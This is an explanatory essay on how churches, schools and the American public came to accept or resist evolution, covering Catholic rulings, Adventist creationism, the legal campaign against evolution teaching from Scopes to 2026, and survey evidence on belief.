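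*Dealing with Darwin* (2016), the British Society for Literature and Science's review of the book, summarises it as finding that responses to Darwin were always also about something else, such as control of education, national politics or cultural identity. This is a persuasive argument that doctrine was not the sole cause. The claim that local quarrels shaped the responses is harder to test, because a historian who looks for a local quarrel will generally find one, whatever the outcome. Responses also varied within cities. John Duns, who taught natural science at Rainy's own college, had attacked the *Origin* in print. Holmes, in *Creation, Evolution and the New Cosmic Philosophy*, describes an Irish Presbyterian minister, William Todd Martin, who in 1887 called himself a creationist and accepted that species change. The evidence also comes mostly from professors and ministers, who were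 most exposed to such quarrels, and provides little information about what their congregations believed.

### The Catholic Church

In 1860 a council of German bishops in Cologne condemned the idea that the first humans arose by spontaneous transformation from animals, but its decision applied only locally. Martínez (2009), in *Negotiating Darwin*, reports that no pope or Vatican department mentioned evolution in an official document before 1950. Rome also put no book by Darwin or Huxley on the Index, its list of prohibited books. Officials did ban several popular works that used evolution to attack religion, but internal reports indicate they objected mainly to the attacks. They usually examined a book only after someone complained about it, and the complaints tended to concern Catholic authors.

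Martínez wrote his article about a book of the same name, which he and two colleagues based on Vatican archives that opened in 1998. They studied six Catholics who tried to reconcile evolution with doctrine. Hess, in *Negotiating Darwin*, a review of the book, sets out how differently Rome treated them:

- St George Mivart, an English zoologist, argued in 1871 that the human body had evolved and that God had then given it a soul. Rome left this book alone. It later condemned him for his views on sin and punishment.
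- Dalmace Leroy, a French Dominican, defended the evolution of species in 1887 and in an expanded edition of 1891. He thought the Church would lose credibility if it refused even to consider that evolution had prepared the body for the soul. After a complaint in 1894 he agreed to retract. Officials forbade a reprint but did not publish their decree.
- John Zahm, a priest and professor of physics at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, published *Evolution and Dogma* in 1896. Officials ordered him to stop distributing it and again kept the decree private. Zahm complied and never retracted.

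Zahm's case also involved politics, since Pope Leo XIII was then campaigning against "Americanism", the liberal attitudes he suspected American Catholics of holding. Another review, *Negotiating Darwin* in Reviews in History, finds that the real dispute was over who had the final authority to interpret scripture, and that the memory of Galileo's condemnation made Rome cautious. Individual authors suffered, but secrecy, intentionally or not, left the Church with no public ruling to take back when the evidence improved.

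By the 1930s Church officials had relaxed somewhat, and Pius XI chose not to suppress a book by the priest Ernest Messenger on the evolution of the human body. The Church's first general statement on evolution came on 12 August 1950 in *Humani generis*, an encyclical (a letter to the bishops on doctrine). In it, Pius XII (1950) wrote that the Church "does not forbid" experts to investigate whether the human body came from earlier living matter. But Catholics had to believe that God creates each soul directly, and experts had to weigh the arguments on both sides and submit to the Church's judgement. Catholics could not accept polygenism, the theory that humanity descends from more than one original couple, because the Church taught that people inherit original sin from a real individual, Adam. Pius also rebuked people who spoke as if the evolution of the body were already certain, as biologists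 had done for decades.

The drafts of *Humani Generis* show that the concession was reluctant. Kemp (2023) reports in *Humani Generis & Evolution* that the Latin editor had written that the Church "permits" such research, and that Pius changed the verb himself in the last days before publication. The committee had, however, dropped a sentence saying that the plain words of scripture were rather unfavourable to evolution. Vatican officials were more troubled by polygenism, the idea that humans descend from more than one original couple. In January 1950 their theological advisers voted 13 to 2 for a separate decree against it, but the cardinals preferred to wait.

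Forty-six years later, in *Message to the Pontifical Academy of Science on Evolution*, John Paul II (1996) wrote that new findings led to the recognition of evolution "as more than an hypothesis". He was impressed that independent lines of research had converged without anyone planning it. He kept the teaching that God creates the soul directly, and he rejected any theory that treats the mind as a mere product of matter. He described the appearance of humans as an "ontological leap" (a change in kind, not only in degree). He did not repeat the rule about a single Adam.

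Even this message was open to dispute. The Vatican newspaper's English edition first reported the pope as recognising "more than one hypothesis" within the theory, and later corrected it. EWTN, an American Catholic broadcaster, insists in a note to its copy of the text that evolution has not progressed beyond a hypothesis in biology. But the Los Angeles Times' *Evolution Is ‘More Than Just a Theory,’ Pope Declares* judged that the statement was unlikely to unsettle many Catholics, whose schools had taught evolution for years.

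### The terms of accommodation

Temple, Warfield, Woodrow and the two popes all reconciled evolution with Christianity in roughly the same way. They first limited what they took Genesis to teach, so that a scientific account of the body no longer contradicted it. They then conceded, or at least allowed, that the body had animal ancestors. But they insisted that God created the soul directly and governed the whole process, including any part that looked like chance.

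Some of these terms were more vulnerable to new evidence than others. Fossils can't show whether an animal had a soul, so new discoveries in biology could not threaten that doctrine. But the belief that all humans descend from a single couple is a claim about ancestry, and geneticists now estimate that the human line never fell below several thousand people. A church that accepts evolution but still insists on Adam as the ancestor of all humans may have to revise its position.

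The state of the science also helped churches accept evolution. Temple, Warfield, Woodrow and Zahm all wrote at a time when many scientists accepted evolution but doubted that natural selection was its main cause. If scientists had agreed on natural selection from the start, it would have been much harder to fit providence into evolution.

Churches differed in who had the authority to rule on evolution. A pope could set terms for all Catholics, but he moved slowly and had to avoid contradicting his predecessors. The southern Presbyterians decided by majority vote, which allowed a popular reaction to overrule the specialist they had appointed. Anglicans had no procedure for ruling on the question and were the quickest of the three to come to terms with it.

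### The Adventists and the young Earth

The usual compromise was much harder for Seventh-day Adventists to accept. They keep Saturday as the Sabbath because God rested on the seventh day of creation. If the six days were long ages, the reason for a weekly Sabbath disappears. Ellen White, the church's prophet and co-founder, also reported a vision in which creation took an ordinary week, and attributed fossils to Noah's Flood.

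George McCready Price, a Canadian Adventist with little scientific training, turned this into a theory of geology. In books from *Illogical Geology* (1906) to *The New Geology* (1923), he argued that geologists reasoned in a circle, dating rocks by their fossils and then arranging the fossils to suit evolution. Without that assumption, he thought, a single flood could have buried everything at once. Geologists found this easy to answer, because earlier geologists had worked out most of the order of the rocks before Darwin by looking at which layers lay on top of which, and many of them did not believe in evolution.

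At first, few Christians outside Price's church adopted his timescale. Most American fundamentalists of the 1920s accepted an ancient Earth, either by reading the days of Genesis as ages or by placing a long gap before the six days. Numbers writes in *The Creationists* that this changed with *The Genesis Flood*, published in 1961 by the theologian John Whitcomb and the engineer Henry Morris, a Baptist. The book revived Price's arguments but played down his name, partly because many evangelicals distrusted Adventists. It persuaded a large conservative Protestant readership that the Earth was only thousands of years old. One form of religious opposition to evolution was therefore spreading a century after the *Origin*, whereas a simple model of delay would predict that it was fading.

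Neither the Adventists nor the Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, have since accommodated evolution. In 1926 the Southern Baptist Convention rejected any theory that humans came from lower animals, although its congregations govern themselves and need not agree. In 2015 the Adventists amended their official creed to specify a "recent" six-day creation. An article in the magazine Northwest Adventists lists the churches that accept evolution and laments that so many Christians have "a low view of scripture".

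### Whether members followed their churches

If a church's official acceptance of evolution changed what its members believed, members of churches that accept evolution should be less likely to reject it. Pew Research Center's *Views about human evolution by religious denomination*, from a large American survey in 2014, gives figures for individual churches. The table compares some of them with each church's official position.

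| Denomination | Official position | Members who said humans have always existed in their present form |
|---|---|---|
| Episcopal Church (Anglican) | Accepts evolution | 12% |
| Presbyterian Church (USA) | Accepts evolution | 29% |
| Evangelical Lutheran Church in America | Accepts evolution | 30% |
| United Methodist Church | Accepts evolution | 35% |
| Presbyterian Church in America | No agreed position | 40% |
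| Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod | Rejects evolution | 45% |
| Southern Baptist Convention | Rejects evolution | 58% |
| Seventh-day Adventist | Rejects evolution | 67% |

The order is as expected, but many members disagree with their church. Over a third of Southern Baptists said humans had evolved. Nearly three in ten members of the Presbyterian Church (USA) said humans had not, although 85% of that church's pastors had called evolution compatible with a creator in a 1998 survey. The survey of members included only 158 people from the smaller Presbyterian Church in America, so the 11-point difference between the two Presbyterian churches is close to what chance could produce.

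In the newest version of the study, from 2023–24, Pew Research Center (2025) found far less rejection everywhere. It reports results for broad traditions:

| Tradition | Evolved, God had no role | Evolved, God guided or allowed it | Always in present form |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 33% | 47% | 17% |
| Evangelical Protestant | 6% | 65% | 26% |
| Mainline Protestant | 23% | 61% | 13% |
| Historically Black Protestant | 12% | 67% | 19% |
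| Catholic | 24% | 55% | 17% |
| Latter-day Saint (Mormon) | 8% | 73% | 17% |

These figures are not comparable with those of 2014, because Pew changed the question. The share of Mormons rejecting human evolution was 51% in the old survey and 17% in the new one, and it is hard to believe that a third of them changed their minds in a decade. The new question, as Branch reports in *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds*, offers evolution under God's guidance as one of three choices from the start. The earlier survey first asked whether humans had evolved at all and mentioned God only afterwards. A researcher quoted by Christianity Today suggests that people often answer such questions to signal their moral position and the group they belong to. A believer may therefore hear a blunt choice between evolution and creation as a question about loyalty. When pollsters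 offer the position Temple and Warfield took, that God guided evolution, nearly two-thirds of evangelicals choose it, including many whose churches never accepted it.

The Catholic figures give less support to the idea that official statements shape what believers think. Catholics have the clearest ruling from the highest authority, yet 80% of them accept evolution, the same share as Americans in general. Almost a quarter of Catholics say that God had no role in evolution, a view John Paul II expressly ruled out.

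Differences between denominations might instead reflect members' education, politics and choice of church. Education looks like the weakest of these explanations. In an earlier Pew survey, college graduates were 21 points more likely than high school graduates to accept evolution, but the difference between mainline and evangelical Protestants was 49 points, according to Religion News Service's *Survey*. Within the Southern Baptist Convention, 20% of the members who rejected evolution in 2014 had finished college, against 14% of those who believed in evolution by natural processes alone, according to Pew Research Center's *Views about human evolution*. The second group had fewer than 200 people, but the result still fits poorly with the deficit model, which would predict the reverse.

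Politics is harder to separate from religion. In 2024 Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* found that majorities of conservatives, Protestants and weekly churchgoers believed in strict creationism. These groups overlap heavily, so we can't tell from the percentages alone which characteristic matters most. But religion does not make people doubt science in general. Pew Research Center's *Highly religious Americans are less likely to see conflict* (2015) found that religion was strongly connected to opinion on only a handful of scientific topics.

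The most serious difficulty is that people choose their churches. Among Southern Baptists, 69% of those who rejected evolution attended services every week, compared with 28% of those who believed it happened through natural processes alone. Regular sermons may have persuaded people to reject evolution, or people who already accepted it may have stopped coming. Whole congregations sometimes leave too, as in 1973, when conservative congregations formed the Presbyterian Church in America after leaving the southern Presbyterian church, which had accepted evolution four years earlier. They had wider complaints about liberal theology, but their departure would have made the parent church look more favourable to evolution even if no individual had changed their mind. To separate the effect of persuasion from that of choice of church, researchers would need to follow the same people for years, before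 and after a church changed its position.

Beliefs can also change without a change in doctrine. Discover's *Which religious groups are Creationist*, drawing on Numbers, reports that the share of students at Brigham Young, a Mormon university, who denied human evolution rose from 36% in 1935 to 81% in 1973. The article says that Mormons have no distinctive doctrinal objection to evolution and attributes the change to their growing identification with conservative Protestants. Students at one university are not a representative sample, but a 45-point rise is too large to dismiss. The attitudes of conservative Protestants seem to have influenced these students more than their own church's teaching did.

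## The American campaign against teaching evolution

In the 1920s, conservative Protestants campaigned to keep evolution out of American public schools, and three states made it a crime to teach that humans descend from animals. After the courts struck down these bans, campaigners tried to have schools teach creationism alongside evolution, first openly and then under other names. They lost almost every case, but they probably still weakened the teaching of evolution. The best study of the question finds that weaker teaching leaves fewer adults believing in evolution. This supports the view that institutional opposition lengthened the delay in Americans' acceptance of evolution, but the campaign began too late, and for decades reached too few students, to explain most of that delay.

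### Why the campaign began in the 1920s

The Scopes trial took place more than sixty years after the *Origin* was published. *Civic Biology and the Origin of the School Antievolution Movement* argues that Americans had no reason to outlaw the teaching of evolution until high schools began teaching it. The paper rejects the idea that Americans first noticed in the 1920s that Darwin contradicted the Bible.

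Few Americans went to high school in the nineteenth century, but enrolment in public high schools grew from about 200,000 in 1890 to nearly two million in 1920. *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (2022), a study by the economist Benjamin Arold, reports that only a quarter of the biology textbooks published between 1900 and 1919 covered evolution, but about a third of those from the 1920s covered human evolution. The theory had mainly concerned naturalists and ministers, but it was now reaching the children of ordinary families in schools funded by their parents' taxes.

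The opposition was also better organised by then. Between 1910 and 1915 conservative Protestants published *The Fundamentals*, the pamphlets that gave fundamentalism its name. Fundamentalists treated the Bible as an authority on natural history as well as on salvation. *An Evolving Controversy* (Berkman and Plutzer, 2012) describes a movement that had spread well beyond the South by the early 1920s, and whose members saw evolution as a growing danger as more children enrolled in school.

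The First World War gave the movement a moral argument. In *Headquarters Nights* (1917), the American biologist Vernon Kellogg described German officers who defended the war as natural selection among nations. William Jennings Bryan, a three-time Democratic presidential candidate, repeated this account. He had resigned as secretary of state in 1915 because he feared the government's policy would lead to war with Germany. Bryan argued that the Germans had learned from Darwinism that might makes right, and that Darwinism discouraged efforts to help the poor at home. He also believed it was destroying students' faith, and he warned in 1925 that teaching it in high schools would "poison the minds of youth".

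Bryan's moral case had some basis. Many biologists of the 1920s supported eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, and some ranked the human races. In *Teaching Evolution After Kennedy and Mahmoud*, a legal history of the dispute, Gouzoules (2026) writes that such views lent some legitimacy to moral criticism of evolution until scientists discredited those views. But Bryan mostly objected to the consequences of believing in evolution, and bad consequences would not show that evolution is false.

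### The Scopes trial

Legislators in at least twenty states considered bills against teaching evolution during the 1920s. The most famous was Tennessee's Butler Act, which forbade public school teachers to deny the biblical story of creation and teach instead that humans descended from "a lower order of animals". The maximum fine was $500. Governor Austin Peay signed the act in March 1925 but did not expect anyone to use it.

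The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which defends constitutional rights, wanted to challenge the law and needed a defendant. John Scopes, a young teacher in the town of Dayton, volunteered. The textbook in the case, George Hunter's *A Civic Biology*, covered both evolution and eugenics, and the state had approved it. Bryan joined the prosecution, and Clarence Darrow, a celebrated criminal lawyer, joined the defence. According to *Protecting evolution* (Cohen, 2026), this was the first trial that Americans could follow on the radio.

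The judge kept most of the scientific testimony from the jury, because the only question was whether Scopes had broken the law. Darrow then called Bryan to the stand as an expert on the Bible. Bryan conceded that the six days of creation might have been long periods, as many fundamentalists of the time believed. The jury took only a few minutes to convict Scopes, and the judge fined him $100. In 1927 the Tennessee Supreme Court upheld the Butler Act but overturned the conviction on a technicality, because the judge had set the fine, which was the jury's job. The ACLU therefore had no conviction to appeal.

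The lawyers had argued mainly about the Tennessee constitution. Federal courts did not yet hold states to the First Amendment's Establishment Clause, which forbids the government to establish a religion.

Many people saw the trial as a humiliation for Bryan, who died five days after it ended. The campaign continued without him. Mississippi passed a ban in 1926, and Arkansas voters approved one in 1928.

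### New forms after each defeat

The bans lasted until the 1960s, largely because nobody tested them. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and the American government responded by paying for better science teaching. The new biology textbooks covered evolution fully, which conflicted with the law in three states. Tennessee repealed the Butler Act in 1967 to avoid a second Scopes trial. Susan Epperson, a biology teacher, sued Arkansas over its ban, and in *Epperson v. Arkansas* (1968) the US Supreme Court held that the ban violated the Establishment Clause because its purpose was to suppress a theory that conflicted with a religious doctrine.

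When campaigners could no longer keep evolution out of schools, they tried to have creation taught alongside it. Tennessee's "Genesis Bill" of 1973, the subject of *Equal Space With Adam and Eve*, required textbooks that discussed human origins to include the account in Genesis. A federal appeals court struck it down two years later. The next laws avoided mentioning the Bible. In 1981 an Arkansas law required schools to balance evolution with "creation science", which it defined as including a recent Earth, a worldwide flood and separate ancestry for humans and apes. After a ten-day trial, Judge William Overton ruled that creation science was not science because it did not appeal to natural law and nobody could test it.

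Louisiana had passed a similar law, which required schools to teach creation science whenever they taught evolution. In *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987) the Supreme Court held that the law unconstitutionally advanced a religious doctrine. Justice William Brennan added that schools could still teach "a variety of scientific theories" about human origins to improve science education. Gouzoules finds this remark odd, and some critics think it encouraged campaigners to look for a theory that seemed less religious.

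Opponents of teaching evolution settled on intelligent design, the claim that living things are too complex to have evolved without a designer. Its advocates usually don't name the designer. In 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, ordered teachers to read a statement to students that evolution was "not a fact" and to mention a textbook on intelligent design. The teachers refused. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2005) a federal district court held that intelligent design was a religious view, not a scientific theory, and that the board's policy violated the Establishment Clause.

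Since then the campaign has relied mostly on "academic freedom" laws, which protect teachers who criticise evolution. Education Week (2006) describes an early Mississippi bill that would have required schools to let teachers discuss "flaws or problems" in evolutionary theory. It failed, but Louisiana passed a similar law in 2008 and Tennessee did so in 2012. Cohen adds a 2024 West Virginia law that allows students to ask about scientific theories and, in his reading, protects teachers who discuss intelligent design. Such laws are hard to challenge because they don't require anyone to teach anything. They are also much weaker than the Butler Act, which removed human evolution from the classroom.

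### Laws and cases of 2025 and 2026

Some legislators have gone back to naming intelligent design openly. A 2025 North Dakota bill would have put it in the state's science standards as "a viable scientific theory", but lost by 25 votes to 22. An Arizona bill would have required it in any public school that taught evolution by natural selection. Its sponsor called intelligent design "just another word for creationism", according to *“Intelligent design” bill in Arizona* from the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution. That bill failed. An Oklahoma bill expired in committee on 5 March 2026, according to NCSE's *Oklahoma's mandatory “intelligent design” bill dies*. Secular groups have drafted a model law to keep creationism out of public schools. NCSE's *In Kentucky, a fifth bill that seeks to protect evolution education* counts five bills based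 on it, in four states.

In Florida the dispute was over how much emphasis to give evolution. The state published draft science standards in September 2026 that never defined evolution, and officials said they wanted to avoid "adult ideological contests". Teachers complained that the draft barely mentioned evolution or climate change (Blad, 2026, *Florida's 'Anti-Ideology' Science Standards Downplay Evolution, Climate Change*). After about 1,800 public comments, the state restored evolution in late November, according to ArcaMax's *After criticism, Florida adds evolution back into science lessons*. Glenn Branch of NCSE still wants the state board to reject the standards when it votes on 16 December, partly because they no longer describe evolution as fundamental to biology.

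The constitutional protection for teaching evolution has also become less secure. Courts decided *Edwards* and *Kitzmiller* with a test from 1971 that required a law to have a secular purpose. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the Supreme Court replaced this with a test based on history and tradition, which offers little guidance on modern science lessons. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), it sided with parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons that used LGBTQ-themed books, holding that exposing children to ideas that threaten their parents' faith can burden religious freedom. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that parents could object to evolution lessons next. Gouzoules expects courts to keep protecting evolution lessons, but also expects more parents to request exemptions and more schools to cut the subject to avoid trouble.

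### Textbooks after Scopes

A campaign against teaching evolution can slow public acceptance even if it loses in court. If publishers and teachers cut evolution to avoid complaints, students learn less about it, and fewer of them may accept it as adults. Campaigners can also persuade people that scientists disagree about evolution, or make rejecting it a sign of loyalty to a group, but these effects are harder to measure than what schools teach.

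Gouzoules bases his forecast partly on what happened after the Scopes trial of 1925. The standard account comes from *Effects of the Scopes Trial* (1974), in which Grabiner and Miller concluded that textbooks "downgraded their treatment of evolution with almost nobody noticing". This implies that the teaching of evolution declined after a trial that evolutionists believed they had won. The article developed partly from Miller's undergraduate thesis, for which he had surveyed publishers and the state authorities that approved textbooks. Stephen Jay Gould, Ronald Numbers and Edward Larson all repeated the account.

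Textbook History, a website on American schoolbooks, disputes this version. The usual example is a biology textbook by Truman Moon, which lost its portrait of Darwin and, by 1933, the word "evolution". But Moon replaced Darwin's portrait with Louis Pasteur's in 1924, the year before the trial. The book's coverage of evolution also grew from 17 pages in 1921 to 68 in 1933, under the label "racial development". According to the website, Grabiner and Miller knew of such complications, but later accounts left them out.

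The disagreement is partly about what counts as teaching evolution. A student could have learned a good deal of evolutionary biology from Moon's book without learning what scientists called it. Gouzoules reports that its successor, used by a large share of American students, also left out human evolution until the early 1960s. Leaving out human evolution matters more for public belief than leaving out the term, since most religious objections were about humans.

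The campaign may have done more to slow the spread of evolution teaching than to reverse it, because most textbooks had ignored the subject before 1920. Teachers also did not abandon it everywhere. Genetic Literacy Project's *Only 67% of schools teach evolution is 'settled science'* mentions a national survey from 1939–40 in which about half of biology teachers taught evolution as a central principle.

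The evidence of pressure on publishers is more direct for the 1970s. Texas chose textbooks for the whole state, and publishers could not easily ignore such a large customer. A 1974 Texas rule required books to identify evolution as "only one of several" explanations, according to Education Week (1984). Time's *Putting Darwin Back in the Dock* reports that many publishers complied by stating that evolution was a theory rather than a fact, and that textbooks were giving it less space. Because publishers sold the same books elsewhere, campaigners in one state could weaken lessons on evolution in others.

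### What biology teachers teach

*Evolution and Creationism in America's Classrooms* (Berkman, Pacheco and Plutzer, 2008) reports the first nationally representative survey of how American teachers handle evolution. In spring 2007, 939 public high school biology teachers responded, a rate of 48%. They spent an average of 13.7 class hours on evolution. Only 2% left it out, although 17% did not cover human evolution. A quarter spent some time on creationism or intelligent design, and nearly half of those teachers presented it as a valid scientific alternative.

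Berkman and Plutzer later classified teachers as firmly teaching evolution only if they presented the evidence for it and used it to unify the whole course. Penn State reports that 28% of the teachers met this standard, while 13% explicitly advocated creationism or intelligent design. According to Scientific American, the remaining 60% or so avoided the conflict or taught both views and let students choose.

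Researchers repeated the survey in 2019. The table compares the two years by a looser standard, based only on the message teachers said they emphasised.

| Message to students | 2007 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution is established science | 51% | 67% |
| Both evolution and creationism are scientifically valid | 23% | 12% |
| Neither message | 18% | 15% |
| Creationism is a valid scientific alternative | 9% | 6% |

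The average time teachers spent on human evolution also rose from 4.1 to 7.7 class hours. Teachers who were already working in 2007 gave much the same messages in 2019 as those who started later, so many must have changed their lessons. Most states had by then adopted new science standards that gave evolution a central place. Teachers may describe their lessons too favourably, but that would explain the change only if they did so more in 2019 than in 2007.

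The 2007 survey also suggests that much of the weak teaching did not depend on laws or official standards. About 16% of the teachers believed that God had created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years, compared with 48% of the public in a poll that spring. These teachers spent 35% fewer hours on evolution than their colleagues. Differences between states accounted for at most 11% of the variation in teachers' hours. Berkman and colleagues link the remaining variation, among teachers in the same state, to personal beliefs, college training and probably pressure from local parents.

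### Arold's study of state standards

Comparing states can't show whether evolution lessons change what people believe as adults, because states that teach evolution thoroughly may have less religious populations that would accept it anyway. Comparing students has the same weakness. Moore and Cotner (2008) found that college students who remembered creationism in their high school biology lessons gave more creationist answers, but those students may also have grown up in more creationist communities.

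Arold used changes in state science standards, the official lists of what public schools should teach. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states expanded their coverage of evolution and 15 reduced it. These decisions reflected state politics, but the exact year of each change depended on election dates, board members' terms and how long the drafting took. Students a year or two apart in the same state therefore learned under different standards for reasons largely unrelated to their own beliefs.

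He compared students who started high school just before and just after a reform, then subtracted the change over the same period in states without a reform. Suppose belief rises from 50% to 58% in a state that expands its coverage, and from 50% to 53% elsewhere. The estimated effect is 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Arold applied it to all the states at once with an equation that, in simplified form, is:

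outcome = β × evolution score + personal characteristics + state + school cohort + survey year + error

The evolution score comes from expert reviews of the standards and runs from 0, for no coverage or creationist coverage, to 1, for very thorough coverage. The state term removes lasting differences between states, and the cohort term removes national changes from one school year to the next. Personal characteristics include the religion someone grew up in. The number β is the effect of raising the score from 0 to 1.

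| Outcome | People in the sample | Average | Effect of moving from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution questions answered correctly at the end of high school | Over 15,000 | 32% | +5.8 points |
| Adults who believe humans developed from earlier animals | Over 1,800 | 58% | +33.3 points |
| Adults who work in the life sciences | Over 6 million | About 0.15% | +0.035 points |

The career effect looks tiny, but it is an increase of 23% in a very small group, and most of it was in biology.

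Arold then checked for effects that should not exist if the lessons were responsible. The reforms did not change students' knowledge of other scientific topics, or adults' religion or politics. They had no visible effect on private school students, whose schools did not have to follow the standards, though that estimate is imprecise. He also assigned reform years to the reforming states at random a thousand times, and his real estimates for knowledge and belief were larger than at least 95% of the estimates this produced.

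This is good evidence that lessons affect belief, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Based on the reported p-value, the plausible range for the effect on adult belief is roughly 12 to 55 points. It is strange that reforms that raised test scores by 6 points raised belief by 33. Students may have remembered the details less well than the fact that scientists accept evolution. The results were clearest in states that cut coverage of evolution. In states that expanded it, the estimates for the full sample were small and could have been due to chance.

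The 33-point figure is also the difference between two extremes. The average score among the students in the knowledge test was 0.65, and Arold calculates that belief would rise by about a fifth, or 12 points, if every state had very thorough standards.

Arold's finding can be reconciled with two studies that seem to contradict it. Berkman and colleagues attributed little of the variation in class hours to states, but standards can change the average lesson even when teachers within a state differ widely. Belin and Kisida (2014), in *Science Standards, Science Achievement, and Attitudes About Evolution*, found no relationship between the quality of a state's standards and its students' achievement in science generally, whereas Arold found an effect only on evolution.

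The reforms had a large effect on people raised as mainline Protestants and a smaller one on those raised as evangelicals or without a religion. Many of the non-religious already accepted evolution, and evangelicals may have heard stronger arguments against it at home and in church. Cutting evolution from lessons therefore probably affects people with moderate views most, rather than the campaign's own supporters.

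### How much of the delay the campaign explains

The campaign cannot explain the first sixty years of the delay, when most Americans never studied biology in high school and there was little teaching to suppress. Its reach remained limited for some time afterwards, because only about a quarter of American adults had finished high school in 1940.

The campaign's later effect can be roughly estimated. If half of a mid-century generation studied high school biology, and the campaign reduced the score of their lessons from 0.65 to 0.2, Arold's estimate implies that it lowered belief in that generation by 0.5 × 0.45 × 33.3, or about 7.5 points, with a range of 3 to 12 points given the uncertainty in his estimate. If public acceptance was rising by a third of a point a year, a 7.5-point reduction would delay majority acceptance by a little over twenty years, perhaps a fifth of a lag that lasted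 a century. The weakest assumption is that schools would otherwise have taught evolution as thoroughly as they did in the 2000s, and the campaign's effect would be smaller if they would have taught it less thoroughly.

The calculation leaves out effects outside the classroom. Decades of public campaigning against evolution may have made the theory look more doubtful than it was, and made rejecting it part of being a conservative Protestant. This could help explain why creationism spread among Mormon students in the mid-twentieth century. No study has measured how large these effects were.

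Public disbelief also helped cause the campaign. Arkansas voters approved their state's ban in 1928, and Dover's school board was elected. In a 2005 Pew poll that Berkman and Plutzer cite, 57% of Americans wanted schools to teach creationism along with evolution. Some teachers would have avoided the subject even without a law, because they rejected evolution themselves or feared parents who did. The campaign helped preserve this disbelief, but it does not explain why so many Americans objected to evolution before anyone organised them.

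## What polls show about public belief in evolution

In about 2016, a majority of Americans agreed for the first time in three decades of polling on the same statement that humans developed from earlier animals. American naturalists had accepted common descent some 140 years before. The length of this lag depends heavily on how pollsters word the question. In national polls since 2018, the share of Americans who reject human evolution ranges from 17% to 40%. Evolution is far more widely accepted in Japan and much of Europe, where the public encountered the same science. Many Americans who reject evolution seem to know what the theory says.

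### One statement since 1985

Jon Miller, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, produced the longest series of surveys on a single statement about evolution. Since 1985, the surveys have asked American adults whether it is true that "human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of ...". Miller, Scott and colleagues (2021) combined these surveys through 2020 in *Public Acceptance of Evolution in the United States*. They counted people who called the statement definitely or probably true as accepting evolution.

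For about twenty-five years the public split almost evenly on evolution. Acceptance then rose, reaching a majority in 2016 and 54% in 2019, when 36% rejected the statement. In 2020, 52% accepted it and 36% rejected it, according to NCSE's *Evolution accepted by a majority of Americans at last*. In a survey published in 2015, about 98% of scientists accepted human evolution, about 44 points more than the public in 2019.

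Most of the rise in acceptance came from people who had been unsure. *Public Acceptance of Evolution* (Miller, Scott and Okamoto, 2006) reported that in 2005, 40% of Americans accepted the statement, 39% rejected it and 21% did not know. By 2019 acceptance was 14 points higher but rejection was only about 3 points lower, so the share who did not know had fallen by about 11 points.

The size of the rise is less certain than these figures suggest. The 40% for 2005 came from a true-or-false question, whereas the 2021 paper describes a question with four graded answers. The General Social Survey, a long-running national study, also uses a true-or-false question. In that survey, 49% answered "true" in 2014, 52% in 2016 and 49% in 2018, according to NCSE's summaries of the 2016, 2018 and 2020 editions of *Science and Engineering Indicators*, a federal report. These results support a rise since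 2005 but not a secure majority.

Religious fundamentalism was the strongest predictor of rejecting evolution. Miller's team measured it with five items: belief in a personal God who hears prayers, a literal reading of the Bible, how often people attended services, how often they prayed, and agreement that "we depend too much on science and not enough on faith". In 2019, 32% of those who scored highest accepted evolution, compared with 91% of those who scored lowest. The last item probably exaggerates the link, because it partly measures distrust of science, which is likely to make people doubt evolution whatever their religion.

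Adults were more likely to accept evolution if they had a college degree, had taken college science courses or had higher civic science literacy, a measure of whether someone understands enough science to follow public debates about it. *Evolution Denial Survey* (2021), a blog essay on the paper, reports that 74% of scientifically literate adults accepted evolution, compared with 45% of other adults. Further schooling that stopped short of a college degree made no difference. The researchers used a structural equation model, which estimates many relationships at once and so accounts for the possibility that, for example, religious people take fewer science courses. But because each survey questioned different people, the surveys cannot show whether science courses persuade students or attract students who already accept evolution.

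### Gallup's three options

Gallup has asked a different question since 1982. It asks respondents which of three views of human origins comes closest to their own. The table shows selected years from Gallup (2024), and the last column adds the two evolution options together.

| Year | Evolved, God guided | Evolved, God had no part | God created humans in present form within 10,000 years | Total saying humans evolved |
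|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 38% | 9% | 44% | 47% |
| 1999 | 40% | 9% | 47% | 49% |
| 2006 | 36% | 13% | 46% | 49% |
| 2012 | 32% | 15% | 46% | 47% |
| 2017 | 38% | 19% | 38% | 57% |
| 2019 | 33% | 22% | 40% | 55% |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% | 37% | 58% |

The two series largely agree for 2019. Miller found that 54% accepted evolution, and Gallup's two evolution options add up to 55%. Creationism was still the most popular answer in Gallup's poll because people who accepted evolution were split between those two options. The biologist Jerry Coyne compares the polls this way in a blog post, *Public acceptance of evolution grows in the U.S.* (2021). He prefers Gallup's question because it separates people who believe God guided evolution from those who accept it as biologists teach it.

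In the mid-2000s, however, Gallup's total was about ten points higher than Miller's, and it has grown less since. Miller's question made it easy to say "not sure", and a fifth of respondents did so in 2005, while only about 5% gave Gallup no view. Many people who could not say whether humans descended from animals were apparently able to choose an answer once they could give God a role. The steep rise in Miller's figures after 2009 therefore partly reflects people becoming willing to answer.

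The share of Americans who say humans evolved and God had no part in the process rose from 9% to 24% over four decades, the most consistent change in Gallup's figures. Gallup connects this rise with the decline of religion in America over the same period.

### Pew's wording experiment

Pew Research Center's older two-step question asked whether humans evolved and mentioned God only after people had answered. Pew suspected that this led some believers to choose the creationist answer to show that they believed in God.

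In spring 2018, Pew Research Center randomly assigned 2,537 adults to answer either a two-step version of its evolution question or the single question with three options that it now uses (Pew Research Center, 2019). Among those asked the two-step version, 31% rejected evolution, compared with 18% of those asked the single question. Because the assignment was random, the wording must explain nearly all of the 13-point difference.

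The effect was much larger among devout Protestants, as Funk (2019) shows in *How highly religious Americans view evolution depends on how they're asked*.

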